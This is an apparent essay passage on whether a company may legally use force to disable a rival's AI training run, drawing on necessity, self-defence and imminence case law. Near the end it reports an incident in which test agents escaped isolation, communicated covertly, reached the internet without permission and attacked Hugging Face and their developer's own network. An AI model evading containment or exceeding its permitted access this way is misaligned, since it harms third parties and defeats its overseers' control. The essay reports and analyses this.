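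Hoffmann distinguished several situations in which the police will not act. When protesters obstructed a survey for a nuclear power station and the police refused to remove them, the Court of Appeal held that the electricity board could use reasonable force itself, although Lord Denning suggested that it put up barbed wire instead. The board was defending its own interests, but someone who acts for the community has much less freedom. He can ask a court to order the authorities to enforce the law, and if that fails he must use democratic methods.

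The authorities may also decline to act because they think the activity is lawful. In *Monsanto v. Tilly*, protesters who wanted to dig up genetically modified crops claimed to be protecting the public. The environment department had licensed the planting, so everyone knew that it would not intervene. The Court of Appeal held that this did not entitle the protesters to trespass. They could challenge the licence in court or campaign for a new law.

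The acting company is more like the protesters in that case than like the electricity board. The protesters feared a new technology that the responsible officials had decided to allow, and the owners disagreed about the danger. The company might answer that nobody has licensed the rival's run. That difference is real, but Hoffmann's reasoning covers disputes about what the law should be as well as challenges to a particular licence.

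Three of the other four judges agreed with Hoffmann's remarks on private force, so the remarks carry considerable weight even though the appeals would have failed without them. Later courts have followed them. *Necessity, Non-Violent Direct Activism and the Stansted 15*, by Cammiss, Hayes and Doherty, discusses the case of fifteen protesters who stopped a deportation flight at Stansted airport. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions because the trial judge had misdirected the jury about the offence, but it rejected their plea of necessity, holding that in a functioning democracy they should have pursued their claims by conventional means.

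Cammiss and colleagues use the phrase "Hoffmann's Bargain" for the treatment Lord Hoffmann offered peaceful protesters. The protesters keep the damage in proportion and accept their punishment, and in return the courts sentence them leniently. A company trying to halt an AI project could hardly keep its side of this bargain, because it would want to do as much damage as it took to stop the project and would be asking for an acquittal.

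Hoffmann left open whether his reasoning applies to another English defense. Under section 5 of the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a lawful excuse for damaging property if he does it to protect someone else's property. He must believe that the property needs immediate protection and that his methods are reasonable, but these beliefs need only be honest. In the ongoing-attack case, the company could say it was protecting the hospital's computers. English law might then give it a stronger defense for protecting the computers than for protecting the patients. The excuse would not be a defense to a charge under the laws against private counter-hacking. It also would not help a company that acts 30 days before a training run, when nobody's property needs immediate protection.

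The cases of the Fairford five took six trials and ended in 2007, with three defendants acquitted. Olditch and Pritchard admitted planning to put nuts and bolts into the bombers' engines, but argued that they were trying to prevent civilian deaths. According to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (2007), which welcomed the verdict, the jury acquitted them unanimously after four hours. Prosecutors had reduced or dropped most of the charges against Richards by the time of his retrial, as Stars and Stripes reported in *British protester acquitted after jury deadlocks* (2007). The jury could not agree on attempted arson, and the judge acquitted him.

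A jury convicted Jones and Milling in July. Peace News, a British pacifist paper, reported that Milling received a conditional discharge and had to pay £250 in costs.

The House of Lords' decision about aggression still stands despite the acquittals. Before the appeals, prosecutors had accepted that the five could argue that they were preventing war crimes, which English courts can try. The jurors gave no reasons, so they may have accepted this argument or just sympathized with the defendants. A company could hope for similar sympathy, but the two people convicted were those who had succeeded in disabling equipment, which is what the company would be doing.

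### Writers who fear AI and reject private force

Some people who think AI may kill everyone also hold that only governments should use force to stop it. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, and David Krueger, the AI researcher who supported Wynd Kaufmyn, wrote *You can't trust violence*. Both condemned the attack and addressed people who might imitate it, not companies considering disabling a competitor. They make two kinds of argument, which apply differently to a company.

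Yudkowsky's moral argument is that people in a well-run state can predict and avoid official violence, whereas private violence may come from anyone, for reasons the victim could not have known. Someone who pays his taxes knows that nobody will shoot him over them. The law may be unjust, but even a person who dislikes it can learn the rules, because only a few authorities make them.

Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that would gather the specialized chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons. He thinks the members should announce this in advance, so that no government provokes an attack by mistake. Krueger similarly finds it hard to imagine a more legitimate use of violence than a government using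 it to prevent everyone's death.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay agreed that force is better when it is predictable but denied that it must come from the state. This reader argued that when the English Parliament fought Charles I, the king had been breaking the rules, and Parliament's use of force was legitimate because Parliament followed them. A company could try to use this point by publishing a rule in advance, such as a promise to disable any project that fails a certain safety test. Its rivals could then predict when the company would act and avoid triggering the rule.

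But other developers could publish rules too. A rival might have to satisfy five competitors at once, each with its own test that it could change freely. The list of people who might use force would grow, which Yudkowsky wants to prevent. Parliament could at least claim to represent the country, but a competitor would be imposing rules on a rival that never agreed to obey it and has no vote on those rules. Andrew Critch's view that it matters who shuts down dangerous hardware has the same basis.

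Yudkowsky also argues that violence would fail, because if one researcher or company stopped, others would continue the work. He writes that killing puppies will not cure a child's cancer, however sure the father is that the child has it, and that desperation does not make a useless act useful. He adds that nonviolent movements have a better record. Krueger supports the same claim with research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, but he admits that they studied campaigns for independence or regime change, which had much broader aims than stopping AI.

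A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues combined experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Reports of peaceful protest made readers more favorable to the cause, with a fairly small effect size of 0.25. Reports of violent protest had no clear effect in either direction. These results support peaceful protest but do not show that violence backfires. They are also poor evidence about a company, which would be trying to switch off machines and would not need to win anyone over.

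The prediction that private force will fail is strong against someone who attacks a single executive and fairly strong in the planned-run case, where another developer may repeat the run. It is much weaker in the all-rivals case, because the company disables everyone who could take over the work. Someone who objected to private force only because it fails would have no objection to a company that succeeded.

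Yudkowsky does not take that position. When people asked whether terrorism would be acceptable if it worked, he denied having said so and referred them to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, where he argues that people easily persuade themselves that they should seize power for everyone's benefit, and should therefore distrust that conclusion when they reach it. The warning applies especially to a company that concludes, after careful thought, that it must shut down all its competitors.

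### Who could act in October 2026

The argument for leaving the matter to public authority is stronger if some authority can act. In the ongoing-attack case, breaking into the hospital's computers is already a crime, and the police and national cybersecurity agencies deal with such attacks. The company can immediately call them, as well as the hospital and the rival. The only doubt is whether anyone will stop the agents before patients come to harm.

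The planned-run case is harder. The European Commission has the widest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangers, so a company that wants to halt a project could give the panel its evidence.

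However, the Act mainly regulates models that developers offer in Europe. It does not require a licence for a training run, and a developer in California might finish the run before offering the model to anyone. The threat of losing the European market could still persuade the developer to wait.

American states have less power over the run. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it gives the public a way to report incidents too. It does not let officials forbid a run in advance. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Mondaq, April 2026).

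The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes it as self-policing, and nobody can enforce it in court. If the rival is one of the six, the company could ask the rival's auditor to examine the planned run. But the president has promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, so he is unlikely to use whatever emergency powers he has to halt a run.

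The company could also sue. Courts can sometimes forbid an activity before it has hurt anyone, but the company would have to persuade a judge that the danger was serious and that it was entitled to bring the case. A disputed 10% estimate might not be enough. But the rival would have to answer the evidence at a hearing, and if the judge refused to intervene, a public official would have made that decision.

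The simplest alternative is to ask the rival to wait. This is more realistic than it was a year earlier, because leading developers have begun to interrupt their own work. Anthropic (August 2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI halted training and other work with tools on its most capable models after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access, as Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

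Both developers stopped because of problems with their own systems, and each decides for itself when to start again. A competitor's forecast would be less persuasive than an agent that had already escaped its restrictions. But because these developers did pause, a company that wants to halt a rival's project could not easily claim it knew that asking the rival to stop would be useless. It would have to ask and give the rival time to examine the evidence.

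So in the planned-run case the company can take its evidence to many people, some of whom can put pressure on the rival. But if the rival is American, there may be no official who has clear legal power to stop the run within 30 days and is willing to use it.

### When the state refuses

The company can argue that the case for public authority fails when the state will not protect people. People give up the right to use force because the state promises to protect them, so they should get the right back if it will not. Hobbes himself, in a passage Hoffmann quoted, said that nobody gives up the right to defend his life where the law cannot arrive in time.

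Thorburn recognizes part of this problem. He notes that the Supreme Court of Canada treats imminence as less basic than the absence of a lawful alternative, which makes it urgent to ask when people can rely on the police. The question has arisen for women whose partners beat them and for people in countries with little rule of law. A woman whom the police have repeatedly failed to protect may have no lawful alternative even if her partner is not attacking her at that moment.

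In her case, however, the state has already forbidden her partner to beat her, and its officers are failing to enforce that ban. If she defends herself, she does what the law required them to do. Nobody has forbidden the rival to start its training run, so a company that disables the project is both making a new rule and enforcing it.

Defenders of public authority can argue that a government's refusal to act is itself a public decision. A government that allows a risky technology may have weighed the danger against the medical research, jobs or military advantage it expects. It may have weighed them badly, but private force would let the losing side overrule the decision.

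How good this answer is depends on what officials have done. If a regulator has studied the company's evidence and allowed the run, the company is asking to overrule it, as the crop protesters did. If nobody in government has looked at the evidence, it is misleading to say that the public has decided anything about this run. A president's general promise not to stifle AI is somewhere in between, since it expresses a policy but not a judgment on a particular project. But when officials have not looked at the evidence, the obvious remedy is to make them look, and thirty days is long enough to do that.

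A better reply for the company is that Hoffmann's advice to campaign for a change in the law depends on people being able to try again if they lose. They normally can, but they couldn't if the run killed everyone.

This is a serious objection, but it applies to more than AI. Elections could not bring back Iraqis whom the bombers killed, yet Hoffmann still did not let the protesters disable the planes. Extinction is far worse because it would also end the process that corrects mistakes. But the rival doesn't believe that its run will cause extinction, and other developers could claim that the acting company's own next run will. A competitor is a poor judge of such disputes. The objection gives governments a strong reason to create an authority that can act quickly, but much less reason to let the company appoint itself.

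Human-rights law provides another recourse when a government refuses to act. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states must protect life as well as refrain from taking it. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum below, two years after experts had warned the authorities. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life, and held that states must regulate dangerous activities, including through licensing and supervision.

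One can argue that advanced AI is such an activity, so governments have a duty to regulate it. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (September 2026), in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...*, called for a comprehensive law and a single regulator. The argument is strongest for dangers that experts have already demonstrated, since the Turkish authorities had a specific warning about one site. The same rule would be harder to apply to a disputed forecast about a system that does not exist yet.

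If the argument succeeds, a government can't defend its inaction simply by calling it a political choice. But the duty belongs to the state, and people can enforce it by suing the state. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the same court ruled for an association of older women who complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. The ruling came more than seven years after they first petitioned the Swiss authorities, and a case that long would end far too late for the planned run. The judgment also did not authorize the association to cut emissions itself, for example by shutting down a power station.

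The argument is weaker in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from private violence. An American company could still say that its government ought to regulate AI, but it would have difficulty finding a court that could order the government to do so.

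A legislature could also give private companies a limited power to act. Thorburn points out that American governments often give private security guards the powers of public police. A statute could let a developer shut down another developer's escaped agents at the request of a named official, or on its own initiative until that official could be reached. It could require the developer to preserve the evidence, hand over control and pay for its mistakes. Such a law would suit the case of an ongoing attack. With a training run still 30 days away, the official would have time to make the decision.

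## Whether the danger is imminent

Thirty days is long enough to show evidence to an official. In the planned-run case, though, the acting company could reply that nobody may have more than those 30 days to act. If the run produces a system nobody can stop, force will be useless afterwards, so the last chance to act comes while the danger still looks remote.

A danger is imminent when it is about to cause harm. Nearly all the defenses open to the company require imminence or something like it. The strength of the company's case on this point depends on the purpose of the requirement. Many criminal lawyers treat closeness in time as evidence that force is necessary, so other evidence could replace it. Others think the requirement has a separate purpose. Much of the debate has concerned abused women who killed their husbands and, after 2003, the invasion of Iraq.

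### The sleeping husband

On June 12, 1985, in Rutherford County, North Carolina, Judy Norman shot her husband in the head while he slept. He had beaten her for about twenty years, forced her into prostitution and often threatened to kill her. The evening before, sheriff's deputies told her they needed a warrant to arrest him, and she answered that he would kill her if she had him arrested. Within an hour she took an overdose. On the day she shot him, she told him she would have him committed for treatment, and he said he would cut her throat before anyone got to him.

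The trial judge did not let the jury consider self-defense. The jury convicted Norman of voluntary manslaughter, and the judge sentenced her to six years in prison. In *State v. Norman* (1989), the Supreme Court of North Carolina upheld the conviction. It held that an imminent danger is one that a person must meet instantly and cannot guard against by calling for help. A psychologist had testified that Norman believed her death was inevitable, but the majority replied that what seems inevitable "at some indefinite point in the future" is not imminent. It feared that a looser rule would let wives lawfully kill abusive husbands based on the wives' own predictions.

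Justice Martin dissented. He thought a jury should judge imminence from the defendant's point of view and in light of everything that had happened to her. He reasoned that for a woman who is never safe, the next attack is always imminent, even while her husband sleeps. Moriarty's *While Dangers Gather* similarly criticizes courts for looking only at the moment of the killing instead of a longer period.

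Under the majority's rule, the planned run is clearly not imminent. The dissent would not help the company much either, because Norman could point to two decades of beatings and to violence that had grown worse over her husband's last three days, whereas the rival has never attacked anyone. The company's best answer to *Norman* is that the court was deciding when a person may kill. Breaking machines is much less serious, so a court might accept a less urgent danger as a reason for it.

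### The captive who strikes early

The criminal law scholar Paul Robinson devised the standard example against a strict imminence requirement. A kidnapper locks a man up and says he will kill him in a week. The kidnapper brings food every morning, which gives the captive a chance to kill him and escape. Robinson thinks the captive need not wait until the kidnapper is about to kill him. On this view, the test is how soon the captive must act to save himself, and the date of the threatened killing matters only because a distant threat can usually be avoided in other ways.

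The Model Penal Code's test of "immediately necessary" force moves in this direction, but Robinson found the wording inadequate because it might require the captive to wait until the last morning. The company would have the same problem, since disabling the project thirty days before the run is not immediately necessary if disabling it three weeks later would work equally well.

The code also requires the defender to be resisting unlawful force "on the present occasion". A week of captivity is plausibly one occasion, but that is harder to say of a training run that starts next month and might produce a system that harms people later.

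Courts have sometimes been stricter than the wording requires. In *Defending Imminence* (2004), Ferzan notes that states with the "immediately necessary" test have typically applied a stricter time requirement than the test's supporters expected. In an Arizona case, for example, an abused daughter had killed her father in his sleep, and the court found too little evidence of immediate danger.

Another criminal law scholar, Joshua Dressler, rejects inevitability as a test because people are harder to predict than tornadoes. They can change their minds, and longer forecasts are more likely to be wrong. A training run is like a tornado in that nobody at the rival chooses whether the system will turn out to be uncontrollable. But people choose whether to start the run, and a month is plenty of time for the rival's managers to postpone it, especially now that leading developers have interrupted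 their own training.

### A need to act and an attack

Kimberly Ferzan, who teaches criminal law, argues that Robinson's approach leaves out the attacker. She imagines two friends who both carry guns. One is having an affair with the other's wife. He expects the wife to confess, and he knows that her husband is jealous and much faster with a gun. His best chance of survival is to shoot the husband before the husband finds out. If a need to act were enough for self-defense, he would be justified in doing so.

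Ferzan argues that self-defense is a limited right to respond to aggression, and that aggression requires an act. In her view, the imminence requirement ensures that there has been such an act, much as the law of attempt requires the defendant to have done something towards the crime as well as wanted to commit it. Without this requirement, she argues, India and Pakistan could each attack the other in self-defense, and nobody could tell which was the aggressor. The same would be true of AI developers that fear one another's projects.

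Ferzan's theory also explains why a kidnapped man may use force on the first morning, whether or not his kidnapper has promised to kill him. The kidnapping is itself a continuing attack on him. Ferzan thinks that if Judy Norman really could not escape, she too was a hostage, and the court was wrong to look only for an imminent threat of death.

Ferzan would allow defensive force even when the harm is not seconds away. In an example she takes from the philosopher Robert Schopp, two hikers in a desert are nearly out of water, and one has repeatedly tried to kill the other. He walks past her with a box of rat poison and vows to fill his canteen at the next water hole and then poison the hole. She has a sprained ankle and can stop him only now. Ferzan thinks she may do so, because his earlier attempts, his threat and his ability to carry it out together amount to an attack that has already begun.

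The rival in the planned-run case has announced a training run and can carry it out, but it has not tried to hurt anyone and does not intend to. So far it has done only what AI developers ordinarily do. On Ferzan's theory, the company can't rely on defense of others even if this is its last chance to stop the run.

This is a convincing account of defense of others, but it leaves open whether the company could plead necessity. Ferzan treats necessity as a different kind of claim, in which the number of people saved matters. She discusses the argument that using force now may cause less harm overall, as when bombing a nuclear facility prevents a nuclear war. She sees this as an attempt to override the limits on self-defense, and thinks it should succeed only in cases of extreme necessity. A company pleading necessity would therefore still have to show an emergency, though not an attack.

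### Continuing danger in German law

German law requires a present attack for self-defense but only a present danger for necessity. German courts accept that a danger can be present for years if it could turn into harm at any time. The usual example of such a continuing danger is a dilapidated building that might collapse tonight or stand until next winter.

In 2003 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, considered a case much like Norman's. A woman had shot her violent husband while he slept, and a lower court had convicted her of murder. She could not claim self-defense because there was no present attack, but there was a present danger because he might have woken and beaten her at any time. The court overturned the conviction and told the lower court to consider whether she had an excuse under section 35. It also warned that the police or a women's shelter would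 normally have offered her another way to escape the danger.

The idea of a continuing danger would help the company most if the rival's escaped agents paused between attacks on the hospital, because the danger would remain present as long as they could resume at any moment. The idea does not fit the planned run, because that system does not exist yet and can't hurt anyone now.

German courts also describe a danger as present when only prompt action can prevent the harm, but they usually add that the harm must otherwise be certain or highly probable. The first part of this test may favor the company, but a company that puts the danger at 10% could hardly show that the harm is highly probable.

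### The last window of opportunity

States have also argued about how imminent a threat must be before they may strike first. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time for deliberation. Many governments and lawyers still start from his formula, though they disagree about whether it suits modern weapons.

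One modern alternative is the "last window of opportunity" test. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of international lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, sets out a version that most of the group accepted. Under this version, a state may act before an attack if the attacker is clearly committed to launching it and the state will lose its chance to defend itself effectively unless it acts now. That chance may come long before the attack. But a state may not strike another state merely for having the ability to attack.

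This test is much more favorable to the company than Webster's. If people can halt the rival's run but cannot stop the finished system, a rule requiring everyone to wait until the system is about to cause harm would leave them unable to prevent it. Robinson's captive has the same reason to act before the knife attack begins.

Israel made an argument of this kind in 1981, when it bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. It said the reactor would soon be operating, and that bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over the city. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A FindLaw commentary compares the reactor with Egypt's behaviour in 1967, when it massed troops on Israel's border and threatened to destroy the country. The writer regards Egypt's build-up as an imminent attack but the reactor as only a potential threat.

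The planned run is more like the reactor, because the rival is clearly committed to a training run but not necessarily to an attack. The raid on Iraq may also have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued that it pushed Iraq into a secret and more determined nuclear weapons programme, which was harder for inspectors to monitor.

The Bush administration used similar reasoning to justify invading Iraq in 2003. It argued that if a country waited until an attack with weapons of mass destruction was imminent, its defense would come too late. After the invasion, searchers found no such weapons. President Bush replied that Saddam Hussein would have been dangerous if he had acquired them. Ferzan points out that this would be a good reply if the need to act early were all that mattered, since a country can need to strike before its enemy has any weapons.

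In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard go further in defending early force. Writing about states, they would let an advanced AI system authorize force against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. They admit that it is nearly impossible to call force a last resort when the threat is years away, so they propose judging necessity as of the later date. A system deciding in 2021 about an attack in 2029 would forecast every move in between, as a chess engine does, and assess whether force would be the last resort in 2029.

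Their comparison with chess assumes a lot. A chess engine knows the rules and can see the whole board, but a company acting against a rival doesn't know what the rival will decide next week. If some system could reliably forecast years of human decisions, the case for acting early would be much stronger. Without one, judging necessity as of a later date hides the uncertainty without reducing it.

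Even if a court accepted the last-window test, the last chance to act in the planned-run case might come after the run begins. Training a large model usually takes weeks or months, and the developer can normally stop partway through. The company would need evidence that nobody could halt this run once it had started, or that a partly trained system could escape.

### Only one chance can be the last

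The usual objection to the last-window test is that people can invoke it every month. A company afraid of a rival could say in January that this was its last chance to stop the rival, and say so again in February. Ferzan makes a similar point about the word "immediately", arguing that if delay makes a defender's chances even slightly worse, it is always immediately necessary to act.

If a company claims in each of twelve months that this is the last chance to prevent the same danger, at least eleven of the claims are false. Different training runs can have different last chances, but a jury will probably be less inclined to believe a company that has already raised false alarms about several of them.

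It can be rational to act before a danger is imminent. Ferzan describes a defender who now has a 70% chance of stopping an attack that is 30% likely. If he waits until the attack is 70% likely, his chance of stopping it falls to 30%. She objects that acting at the earlier time sacrifices the other man's life over a mere probability of attack.

The planned run involves a similar tradeoff. The numbers here are invented, except for the company's 10% estimate. If the company acts now, it has a 90% chance of stopping the run. If it waits, tests partway through will either clear the project or raise the estimate to 50%. The bad result must be 20% likely, because 20% of 50% is the original 10%. The company would act only on a bad result, and by then its chance of success would have fallen to 60%.

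| What the company does | Chance that it attacks a harmless project | Chance that the rival produces an unstoppable system |
|---|---|---|
| Acts now | 90% | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| Waits for the tests | 20% × 50% = 10% | 20% × 50% × 40% = 4% |

Waiting makes the company far less likely to attack a harmless project, but it also raises the chance of an unstoppable system from 1% to 4%. If such a system would kill everyone, that increase amounts to 240 million expected deaths. Anyone who counts only expected deaths would tell the company to act now. Much of the disagreement about imminence is over whether those expected deaths are a good reason to attack a project that is probably harmless.

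Informed people's forecasts of AI progress differ by decades, so they don't establish when the window closes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026). In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus showed August 2028 as the expected date for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

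*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Different definitions explain some of this gap. The institute asked about AI that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than building a successor system. It has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But none of these forecasts is about a system nobody can stop, let alone a particular developer's next run. A jury could reasonably conclude from them that the danger deserves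 attention soon, but not that the last chance to avert it falls this month.

More specific evidence could establish the period in which the company would have to act. The start date of the run helps, but it shows only when training will begin. The company would also need evidence of when people would lose the ability to stop the system, such as tests in which the rival's previous model nearly defeated the controls on it. The company would then have to explain why nobody could halt the new run partway through and why the rival and the authorities would not.

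A rival AI company's preparations would be much weaker evidence of imminent danger than a state's preparations for war. In war, lawyers look for troop build-ups, raised alert levels and hostile declarations, which are at least unusual. The legal philosopher David Luban, whom Ferzan quotes, warns that a doctrine of preventive war would turn ordinary policy decisions, such as which weapons programmes to pursue, into reasons for fighting. Buying chips and hiring researchers are even more ordinary than those decisions.

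The company could make its claim that the danger is imminent more credible by writing down in advance what evidence would persuade it that time to prevent the harm was running out, and giving the document to an independent body. It could not then keep moving the deadline unnoticed. This wouldn't give the company permission to use force, but it would help a court distinguish a real deadline from an excuse.

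### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is the best available guide to cases where an attack is already under way, and it gives little support to a rescuer who wants to disable the project responsible.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack began on July 11 and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. Their communications had dropped sharply by the end of July 13.

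Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the intruders out and told law enforcement. On July 16 it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), saying it still did not know which model was behind the agents. OpenAI's security team received an alert about suspicious activity only on July 19 and began stopping the tests that day. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and announced its involvement the next day, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

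For nine days after the attack began, a rescuer would not have known whose project to disable. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes from OpenAI's own presentation that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

A rescuer who guessed at the source of an attack might have harmed someone innocent. Before the attack on Hugging Face, one agent had taken control of an application belonging to another cloud company's customer, which gave it a base for later attacks. Anyone who traced an attack to that application and disabled it would have damaged a bystander's property.

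By the time OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for about a week. The danger had not ended, because agents spent July 13 to 19 breaking further into OpenAI's own network. Under a strict standard of imminence, the attack would count as finished, but under the German idea of a continuing danger, the agents would count as a danger for as long as they could attack someone else. However, OpenAI could end the tests itself, so nobody else needed to damage its machines.

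OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how serious that behaviour was. A developer's ability to stop its own agents is of little use until it realizes they are out of control. Another company that recognized the agents' behaviour could have helped a great deal by calling OpenAI.

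A developer could also have helped Hugging Face directly, by offering a suitable model and some engineers, without touching anybody else's property. When Hugging Face first tried to analyze records of the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used a model it could run on its own machines.

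Much of the story comes from OpenAI itself, including how it discovered the attack. Wijk and colleagues worked independently, but they mainly studied July 7 to 13 and did not check OpenAI's account of its response. This is also a single incident. A developer whose agents had taken over its controls might not be able to stop them.

In the planned-run case, the incident gives some support to the company's claim that the danger is imminent. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving messages for one another in May and reached the internet without permission later that month, while it was still training models that it never meant to release. A company therefore can't safely assume that a dangerous system will stay contained until its training is finished. But the agents still depended on machines that OpenAI could switch off, so they could still be stopped.

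Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning that "might be the last one we get". If she is right, waiting for clearer evidence is riskier than it looks, because the tests in the table might show nothing wrong. But even if no further warning comes, there may still be time to persuade a developer to postpone its run.

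### The timing of each case

In the ongoing-attack case, the danger is imminent under any of these tests while the agents are inside the hospital's computers. The company must also know whose agents they are and have good reason to think that the rival can't or won't stop them in time. If the agents cut off a system that keeps patients alive, the company may have only minutes to establish both. If the attack has ended, the company probably can't claim defense of others unless it shows that the agents could soon attack again.

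In the planned-run case, the danger is not imminent 30 days before the run. Under *Norman*, it would not be imminent even on the last day, and Ferzan's theory would still require an attack. The company's best argument is the last-window test, but it can use that test only close to the moment when people would lose the ability to stop the system. Even then, it would be asking a court to extend a disputed rule of war to a rival that has no plan to attack anyone. The company might be able to plead necessity at that point, but it would need much better evidence than a date and a 10% estimate.

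In the all-rivals case, the company can't give a date when the harm would occur. It could argue that its last chance to stop every rival comes before any one of them grows too powerful to disable. But the rivals are at different stages, so this supports watching the leading project rather than disabling every project today. The company also can't rely on a continuing danger, because someone could build a dangerous system at any time in the coming decades, and a permission to act for as long as that remained possible would last indefinitely.

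## Whether the rival is an aggressor

Even if the acting company can prove that time has almost run out, it still has to say what the rival has done wrong. Defense of others permits force only against unlawful force, and training an AI model is generally lawful. Under the Model Penal Code, force is unlawful if the victim has not consented to it and using it is a crime or a tort (a wrong for which the victim could sue).

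The rule has exceptions. In *State v. Andrew*, the Kansas Supreme Court held that a person may sometimes act in self-defense even against someone who is lawfully defending a home. But that exception concerns force that someone is using, and a developer that has bought chips and set a date is not yet using force.

American courts have often heard cases against people who attacked a lawful activity because they believed it was killing innocent people. The best-known defendants were opponents of abortion.

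### Attacks on abortion providers

On August 3, 1991, Elizabeth Tilson blocked an entrance to an abortion clinic in Wichita, Kansas, and police arrested her for trespassing. She objected to the word "protester" and said she was on a rescue mission. At her trial, medical experts testified that life begins at conception. The city called no experts because it thought the question of when life begins was irrelevant. The judge acquitted Tilson on the ground that she had trespassed to save a human life.

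The city appealed, and in *City of Wichita v. Tilson* (1993) the Kansas Supreme Court rejected the judge's reasoning. The court did not decide whether Kansas has a necessity defense. But it held that if the defense exists, the harm the defendant prevents must be "a legal harm", and a sincere moral belief that something is harmful is not enough. Abortion was then a constitutional right under *Roe v. Wade*, so it was not a legal harm, and the experts' evidence was irrelevant.

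The court found that every appellate court to consider the question had reached the same result. The only contrary decision it found came from a city court in Rochester, New York, which had allowed the defense for late abortions. It also quoted a Pennsylvania decision for the statement that "a legally sanctioned activity cannot be termed a public disaster". That reasoning could hurt the acting company in a civil case, because the privilege to destroy property without paying for it requires a public disaster to avert.

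Paul Hill went much further than Tilson. On July 29, 1994, outside a clinic in Pensacola, Florida, he shot and killed John Britton, a doctor, and James Barrett, the volunteer who had driven Britton there. He also wounded Barrett's wife. Hill wanted to rely on a Florida statute that permits deadly force to prevent imminent death or great bodily harm to another person. The trial judge refused to allow that defense, and the jury convicted him.

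In *Hill v. State* (1996), the Florida Supreme Court upheld Hill's convictions and death sentences. The statutory sentence he relied on does not contain the word "unlawful", but the court held that a legal abortion can't count as "harm" under it. The court therefore did not need to decide whether a fetus is "another" person. It added that letting people break the law whenever their own beliefs condemned someone else's lawful conduct would lead to vigilantism.

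Scott Roeder tried to avoid this reasoning by claiming that his victim had broken the law. On May 31, 2009, he shot George Tiller, a Wichita doctor who performed late abortions, while Tiller was ushering at his church. A jury had earlier acquitted Tiller of all 19 misdemeanor charges that he had failed to follow the required procedure. Roeder said the acquittal convinced him that legal methods had failed.

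In *State v. Roeder* (2014), the Kansas Supreme Court upheld Roeder's convictions but sent the case back for a new sentence. It reasoned that even if Tiller had broken the rules for abortion providers, the abortions themselves would not have been unlawful force. Similarly, nobody would think it necessary to kill a truck driver for failing to keep his log book up to date. The court also did not consider the next abortions, which were 22 hours away, to be imminent.

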